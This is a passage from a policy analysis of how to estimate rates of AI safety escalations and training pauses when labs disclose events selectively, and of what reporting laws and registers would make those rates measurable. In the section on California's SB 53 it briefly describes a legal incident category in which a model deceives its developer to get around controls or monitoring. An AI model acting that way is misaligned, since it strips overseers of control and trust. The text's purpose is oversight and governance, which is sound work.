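The remaining staff's reaction is what matters for estimating rates. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. If they are right, the disclosure probability at OpenAI fell in October, and a drop in public reports after that would be weaker evidence of fewer escalations. Employees didn't stop talking altogether, since Mills found plenty of sources six weeks later. But an unnamed source's claims are harder to check than those of a researcher who can show an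 evaluator the evidence.

### Missing documents

A late or missing model card may mean that a company is delaying bad news, or that it has less to write about a model it considers unremarkable. Google published the cyber flag for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, almost three months after it released an experimental version of the model without a model card. That gap fits the first explanation, although the tests behind the flag may have come after the experimental release. OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 fits the second.

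A developer's usual reporting habits also affect what its silence means. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety. How much a card covered depended mainly on who made the model and hardly at all on the model's popularity. Cards from Google and Meta tended to mention more safety topics, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to mention few.

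If a developer rarely writes about safety, we learn little about a particular model from a missing safety section. The same omission in a Google model card would be more informative because it would be more surprising. Analysts should compare each document with what the same developer normally publishes.

### Correcting a count for hidden events

The simplest way to allow for hidden events is to add a disclosure probability, d, to the Poisson model. If events happen at a rate of λ per year and each becomes public with probability d, then over t years

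known events ~ Poisson(λ × d × t)

The model contains λ and d only as a product, so the known count isn't enough to estimate either one separately. Frequent events that companies usually hide produce the same record as rare events that they always disclose. Three known events in the 38 months since October 2023 could mean any of the following.

| Disclosure probability | Estimated events | Rate per year |
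|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 12 | 3.8 |

Chance widens the range further. Even if d were known to be exactly 50%, three known events would be compatible with a true total of 3 to 14, assuming every total was equally likely beforehand. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.20 to 2.8 events a year with full disclosure, but 0.20 to 11 if d could be anything from 25% to 100%.

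The limits for d are guesses, but this method can test what a claim about secrecy would imply. For example, if Google DeepMind paused as often as OpenAI and was equally open, there would be an 18% chance of its record showing no pauses. If it was half as likely as OpenAI to disclose each pause, the chance would be 42%. Such a difference in openness is quite possible, because Google promises in its framework to inform governments about some dangers, but not necessarily the public.

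A change in disclosure can also look like a change in the rate. All four known training pauses came in the last five months of the record, which has a 0.03% chance if the rate and the disclosure probability were both constant. If labs instead disclosed 10% of their pauses up to June 2026 and 90% afterwards, with the same true rate throughout, the chance rises to 11%. But that explanation requires about fifteen secret training pauses before July 2026. A pause in training affects many employees and can leave expensive chips idle, so it's hard to believe that fifteen went unnoticed.

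### Bounds on a rate

The economist Charles Manski developed a method that requires no guess about d. It calculates the rate twice, first as if none of the unknown cases were events, then as if all of them were:

lowest rate = known events / all cases
highest rate = (known events + unknown cases) / all cases

Suppose labs released 40 models. Three had restrictions, 25 had none, and 12 lacked enough documentation to tell. The share of restricted releases is then between 7.5% (3/40) and 37.5% (15/40).

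Dropping the 12 unknown cases gives 3 of 28, or 10.7%, which is correct only if the undocumented models were restricted as often as the documented ones. If labs leave out bad news, the true share is probably between 10.7% and 37.5%. If they skip documentation for unremarkable models, it is probably between 7.5% and 10.7%. Knowing why the documents are missing would narrow the range.

Manski's bounds are sound but often too wide to be useful, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow them. With 400 releases and the same proportions, they would still be 7.5% and 37.5%. They also don't account for chance. If the 40 releases are a sample of how labs behave in general, the exact intervals around the two bounds together run from 1.6% to 54%. The bounds also cover only models on the list, so they omit any model that never left the company.

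### Updating on silence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that something happened when a company has said nothing. If p is the probability of an event before considering the silence, then

P(event | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that an event happened and stayed secret, and the bottom is that chance plus the chance that nothing happened. Suppose a lab has a 20% chance of pausing in a given quarter. If it would disclose 90% of its pauses, a quarter of silence lowers the probability that it paused to 2.4%. If it would disclose half, the probability is 11%, and if only 10%, it is 18%.

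In all of these cases silence slightly lowers the probability of a pause, because the formula is based on the assumption that a lab with nothing to report says nothing. That changes if labs normally confirm that nothing happened. Suppose a lab with no pause says so 80% of the time, and a lab with a pause discloses it half the time. The term (1 − p) in the formula becomes 0.2 × (1 − p), and silence raises the probability of a pause from 20% to 38%. Grossman and Milgrom's argument works for the same reason, which is that silence is suspicious when innocent companies usually speak.

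Applying the formula to one quarter after another can mislead. Someone who takes d to be 50% would get an 11% chance of a pause in every silent quarter. But the 50% might reflect doubt about whether the lab discloses all its pauses or none of them. After a year of silence, it is more likely that the lab discloses none, and the chance of a pause in any one of those quarters is 14%. After five years the chance is almost 20%, close to the analyst's original estimate, because the long silence is mostly evidence that the lab doesn't disclose pauses. In practice p is also uncertain, and the same silence could be a reason to lower it, so the result depends on whether the analyst trusts the guess for p or the guess for d more.

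### Comparing two lists

Researchers can estimate the number of hidden escalations with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If most of the second catch is already marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish. For escalations, the two catches are two lists of events, such as one from company documents and one from outside sources, and the marked fish are the events that appear on both.

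Suppose the company list has 6 events, the outside list has 5, and 4 events are on both. That makes 7 different events. Chapman's formula, which is suited to small numbers, estimates the total as

N = (6 + 1)(5 + 1) / (4 + 1) − 1 = 7.4

By this estimate, the two lists together have missed less than one event. That is reassuring only if the lists are independent, and for AI labs they usually aren't. Reporters learned about most of the known pauses from the companies' own announcements, so the lists would overlap heavily even if both had missed many events.

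The correction can be large. If reporters learned of three of the four shared events from the company, those three should come off the outside list, which leaves two events, one of them shared. The estimate rises to 9.5, and its standard error rises from about 0.7 to 3. The bias could also go the other way, because a reporter who wants a scoop may look for events that the company has not announced. That would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

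Even if two lists are independent, no formula can use them to recover events that had no chance of appearing on either. A warning that staff dismiss in an afternoon and never write down for anyone outside the lab is one such event.

### What pilots and doctors report

Aviation has a much better reporting system than AI, but its reports can't be used to calculate incident rates either. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others confidentially report mistakes and hazards to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They have a strong reason to report, because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

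NASA warns that the aviation reports it receives cannot be used to measure how often something happens. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and says these might be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction, because people differ in how much they know about the reporting system and how willing they are to use it. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum, and the public count of AI pauses is also a minimum.

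Medical researchers have gone further and measured how much is missing. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of adverse drug reactions reported by doctors and others with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported.

Dividing a known count by the remaining 6% would multiply it by about 17. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the multiplier could be anywhere from about 6 to 50. When disclosure is rare, a small difference in its probability greatly changes the corrected total.

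The median under-reporting rate is surely too high for AI training pauses. It would turn four known pauses into about 67, but a lab can't fail to notice that it has stopped a large training run, whereas a doctor can easily fail to recognise or report a rash. Flags are more like drug reactions because they are routine and staff can dismiss them quickly. Even serious events can go unreported. In some of the studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, but in several hospital studies it was about 95% for serious ones.

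Researchers could calculate these figures because they had a fuller record to compare with the voluntary reports. In AI, the closest equivalent is METR's comparison of Anthropic's private and public Risk Reports, which covered one company and was mostly about the pace of research. An evaluator with similar access could instead list every pause it found inside a lab and check how many the lab had announced. If it found eight pauses and the lab had announced two of them, the disclosure probability for that lab and period would be 25%.

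## What reporting would make the rates measurable?

Comparing one lab's private records with its announcements would give a disclosure probability for that lab only. Regular reports from every developer would be more useful, and several laws and agreements already require some reporting. However, most of these requirements cover harm that has already happened, and most escalations come before any harm.

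### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the steps they took under their own framework. A designation should therefore appear in the report, and the reports together provide a count of deployed models. But the duty begins only at deployment, so it would have allowed OpenAI to wait 27 days, from August 7 to September 3, before telling the public about the early warning for Astra.

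Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They could include flags and pauses, but the law doesn't require either.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A pause in training doesn't count as an incident, and the July attack on Hugging Face would probably count only if it fitted the fourth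 description.

From January 1, 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. A total of zero would amount to an industry-wide report of no incidents, though only for a very narrow kind of event. The law doesn't require the office to state how many models or evaluations the total covers.

A less noticed provision requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would help anyone counting designations, because it creates much of the change log that Stelling and colleagues found missing.

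California is still adding to its rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported on September 18 that the governor had told state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. In November, his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the legislative session had already ended, so agencies are probably the quickest route to better reporting. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) argue that the way California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

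### New York, the EU and the OECD

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's, so they will capture the same escalations.

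New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IRMI, an insurance publisher, says each report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. California requires the same four items. Neither state asks which threshold the model had reached or what the developer did next, so an analyst couldn't reliably tell from these reports whether an incident led to an escalation. New York's new oversight office can make rules, which may let it ask for more.

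The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report explains their tests and why they consider the risks acceptable. Because the code asks companies to define tiers of risk, the report should show which tier the company assigned to the model. Companies must usually update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public may see only a summary of the report, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

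The EU also has the best source for a denominator. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes a set amount of training computation, and the Commission must publish a list of models that pose systemic risk. The resulting count of models doesn't depend on which ones a company chooses to write about, although it still isn't a count of assessments.

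In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they manage risk in general, and the OECD publishes their answers. Because each company gives one set of answers for the whole organisation, the answers can't be used to count escalations or assessments.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally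 binding.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies agreed to each form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon have published frameworks but are not among the six.

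The federal government also runs a confidential process for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2. Officials may therefore already know about escalations that outsiders cannot count. In a coalition letter of September 9, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged the administration to publish the framework for the review process.

| Report | Covers escalations? | Denominator? | Who sees it, and when |
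|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York transparency reports | Designations and safeguards | Deployed models | Public, by release |
| California internal-use summaries | Possibly | No | State office, usually every three months |
| California and New York incident reports | Incidents only | No | State offices, within 15 days or 72 hours |
| California annual report | Incidents only | No | Legislature and governor, from 2027 |
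| EU Model Reports | Designations and safeguards | Models on the EU market | AI Office, by release and in updates |
| EU serious-incident reports | Incidents only | No | Authorities, within 2 to 15 days |
| OECD questionnaire | No | No | Public, voluntary |
| White House accord | Possibly | Possibly | Company's board, no fixed date |

No report in the table has to list pauses, or assessments that found nothing.

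### A minimal record

A register can be used to calculate escalation rates only if it has one record for each assessment of a model in one domain against one threshold, whatever the result. The table lists the fields and their values for Astra.

| Field | What to enter | Astra | Blank or unclear in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Permanent code and version tested | Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra | Version tested at each stage |
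| Framework version | Version in force at the time | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | – |
| Domain and threshold | One of each | Cybersecurity, Critical | – |
| Evaluation dates | First and last day | A few days up to August 6; more tests by September 1 | Exact dates |
| Result | Score, and the warning score set in advance | 100% on an exploit benchmark; working attacks on a browser and operating system | Warning score |
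| Designation | None, flag or designation, with dates | Flag August 6, designation September 1 | – |
| Basis | Not ruled out, demonstrated or forecast | Not ruled out, then demonstrated | – |
| Action | Safeguards, restriction or pause | Monitoring, isolation, halted work, limited access to advanced cyber uses | Number of jobs halted |
| Start and end dates | One pair for each action | Halt announced August 7 | When each job stopped and resumed |
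| Reason code | Threshold, incident, behaviour, forecast or other | Threshold | Whether the Hugging Face incident contributed |
| Later corrections | Old entry, new entry and date | None known | – |

Even this well-documented case has no usable duration for the August halt, so any estimate of how long threshold-driven pauses last would have to leave out the only clear example.

Each model needs an identifier before it has a release name, or withheld models will have no record. The reason code should allow more than one reason and mark the main one, because several of the 2026 pauses had mixed causes. The form must also accept a pause with no evaluation attached, such as Anthropic's November delay, which concerned a model that did not yet exist.

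An episode number shared by records with a common cause would also be useful. OpenAI's two-week stop in reinforcement learning needs its own record, but the Hugging Face incident was a large part of the reason for it. If the two records shared an episode number, an analyst could count them separately or treat that summer's events as one episode.

The second form is a quarterly page of totals. It would list how many frontier models the developer had in training, in internal use and on release. It would also list how many assessments the developer began, completed and abandoned in each domain, and how many escalations of each kind followed. If a count was zero, the developer would write zero instead of leaving it out.

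Suppose a developer reports 24 completed assessments in a quarter, two flags, no designations and no pauses. The flag rate is 1 in 12, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the designation rate is 12%. Without the page of totals, an outsider would know about two flags at most and could not calculate either figure.

Reporting a zero in writing is also riskier for a company than saying nothing. California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a large developer's compliance with its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation and an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that pauses and then files a zero has made a statement that the attorney general can test, which it could have avoided by staying silent.

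### How many decisions are enough?

The number of decisions needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate near 25% with a margin of 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.01, or about 72 independent decisions. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

Comparing two rates takes more data. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is

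n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Task | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate near 25% to within 10 points | 72 |
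| Estimate a rate near 25% to within 5 points | 288 |
| Estimate a rate near 10% to within 5 points | 138 |
| Tell 10% from 30% | 62 in each group |
| Tell 10% from 20% | 199 in each group |

If the twelve companies with published frameworks each assessed six models a year in three domains, they would produce 216 records annually. Because decisions by the same company resemble each other, these records would provide less information than 216 independent ones. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, they would be equivalent to 117 independent records, and half a year of reports would be enough to estimate a rate near 25% to within 10 points. With a correlation of 0.20, they would be equivalent to only 49. More years of reports from the same twelve companies could never raise that above 60, so the margin of error would not fall below about 11 points.

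That ceiling applies to estimates for AI developers in general, including companies outside the register. It doesn't apply to the average for the twelve companies, or to a comparison of one company's rates before and after a change in its rules. An analyst could use such a comparison to check Karnofsky's suggestion that strict commitments to pause discourage designations. But at 18 assessments a year, one company would need nearly seven years to collect 62 on each side of the change, and inherited designations would make it longer.

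Flags are likely to give useful rates first, because assessments are fairly frequent, flags should be more common than pauses, and each flag can be followed to see whether it becomes a designation. Within a few years, a legislator could have a decent estimate of how many flags never become designations.

### Pause rates would still be uncertain

Full reporting would remove the doubt about how many pauses stay hidden, which accounted for most of the width of the earlier interval.

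A better reporting form can't reduce the remaining uncertainty, which comes from chance. Suppose the industry's four known training pauses in 38 months are followed by four more in the next three years, all fully reported. The 95% interval for the rate, based on all eight pauses, would be 0.56 to 2.6 a year. The average time between pauses could then be anywhere from less than five months to almost two years. The interval would also depend on the pauses being independent and the rate staying constant, both of which looked doubtful in 2026.

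The register would help more by including incidents that did not lead to a pause. If it listed 20 serious security incidents and four led to a pause in training, the share would be 20%, with an exact interval of 6% to 44%. That interval is also wide, but a forecaster could update the estimate after each new incident instead of assuming that every month carries the same risk.

### How nuclear plants and clinical trials report

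American nuclear plants already have a reporting system much like the one AI labs would need. Operators must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a licensee event report within 60 days of discovering certain events, including shutdowns that their operating rules require and activations of the system that stops the reactor. Each report gives the sequence of events, the cause, the corrective actions and any similar events at the plant. The commission publishes the reports, so outsiders can study decisions that caused no harm.

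Operators also report how long each reactor runs. One of the commission's standard indicators is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns, or scrams, per 7,000 hours of operation, about a year's running time for a plant that operates 80% of the time. Dividing by operating hours keeps a plant that was closed for months from appearing safer just because it had fewer chances to shut down.

Operators sometimes shut a reactor down by hand as a precaution, and the industry worried that staff might hesitate to do this if the indicator counted these shutdowns against their plant. A regulator that counted every pause against an AI company would create the same problem. It should probably penalize companies for failing to report a pause, but not for pausing.

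Clinical trial registries show how to record tests before anyone knows their results. A registered trial stays on the register even if its sponsor never publishes it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced they would stop publishing trials whose sponsors had not registered them at the start. Registrations on the American site ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, around the journals' deadline.

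Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. The treatment showed a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, after trial registration had begun. Other practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain all of the fall, but the fall is a reason to be wary of success rates based on results that researchers could choose after seeing the data.

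Registering a trial didn't guarantee that its results would be reported. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. They found in 2020 that 64% of the trials had results posted, 41% within the one-year deadline. The US government had not fined anyone for failing to report. The journals, by contrast, could refuse to publish a paper, which mattered to authors. A register for AI would need a similar gatekeeper, perhaps a government buyer that refuses models from developers with missing records.

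AI companies could follow the registry's order by opening a record before running an assessment. If a company then abandoned a test, it would have to explain the unfinished record.

### Would the reports expose dangerous findings?

A full record could be misused. Details of the flaws that Astra exploited would help attackers, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from an early warning about an unreleased model which weights to steal. A government database of such records would itself be a target.

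Most of the danger in publishing these records comes from the result field. Dates, framework versions, thresholds and reason codes reveal much less, and OpenAI published most of them for Astra within a day of the flag. Developers could file the whole record confidentially, and the regulator could publish counts every quarter and the less sensitive fields after perhaps six months. California already has a confidential channel for internal-use summaries, and its law restricts access to staff who need the information. A regulator would have to expand what the channel collects and publish totals from it.

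Anonymous totals give limited protection when few companies report. If six companies file and one reports a pause, employees and reporters may work out which company it was. Hiding small numbers would prevent this, but it would also remove nearly all the data, because nearly all the numbers are small. Delaying publication is therefore better than anonymity for most fields, and a developer that needs longer could apply for an extension and give a reason. Sponsors of clinical trials can already delay posting some results while they seek approval for a new product.

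### Would labs test less, or change the labels?

A company can lower its designation rate by avoiding its hardest tests or adding easy ones. For example, three designations in 30 assessments is a rate of 10%, and adding 30 assessments that nobody expects a model to fail would cut it to 5%.

The best way to stop skipped or extra tests from distorting the rates is to set the denominator in the rules. The rules would require one assessment per domain and threshold for each new or substantially modified frontier model, and each would count whether or not the company carried it out. A skipped test would then appear as "not assessed", and extra tests wouldn't change the total. But someone must decide when a modification is substantial. California leaves this to large developers, who explain in their frameworks how they decide, so two companies could release similar updates and have different numbers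 of required assessments.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. A developer could call a pause "maintenance" or describe a flag as routine follow-up testing. An auditor could check for this by drawing a random sample of internal decisions, such as halted training jobs and committee referrals, and looking for each one in the register. If the auditor samples 59 decisions that belong in the register and finds them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such decisions are missing. The sample has to come from the company's raw logs, because a list that managers prepared might omit the same events as the register.

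The White House accord will soon put auditors inside six companies, though not necessarily for this purpose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that the accord needs rules for the profession, partly so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that could gain from such rules, but the problem they describe is real, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for an easy one. California's new laws may help, since they set what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York dropped third-party audits from the final RAISE Act.

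Embedded evaluators would see more than auditors who visit once a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at operating plants and limits how long each can stay at one site, so they don't get too close to the staff. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data were a partial equivalent, but METR needed the company's permission and could lose access in future. A government inspector with a legal right to enter would be a stronger check. But governments may struggle to hire enough people who understand the work, and each inspector would be another person who could leak details of it.

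### Would the numbers be comparable?

A shared reporting form could make counts look comparable when they aren't. If OpenAI reported one Critical designation and Google DeepMind reported three, readers would be tempted to rank the companies, even though the two define "critical" differently. A careful company might also look worse because it tests more thoroughly and flags dangerous capabilities sooner.

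The register can reduce this problem by separately recording the developer's own label and a common code for the capability, such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help". An independent reviewer would assign the code based on the test results. Because this takes judgement, reviewers would sometimes disagree, and the regulator should publish how often they disagree.

Even then, comparisons between companies would be the least reliable use of the data. One company's record under an unchanged framework is easier to interpret, and so is the share of its flags that become designations. The nuclear indicator can be compared across plants partly because an hour of reactor operation is much the same at each one. An AI assessment can be an afternoon of automated tests or a month of attacks by experts, and either would count as one assessment in the denominator.
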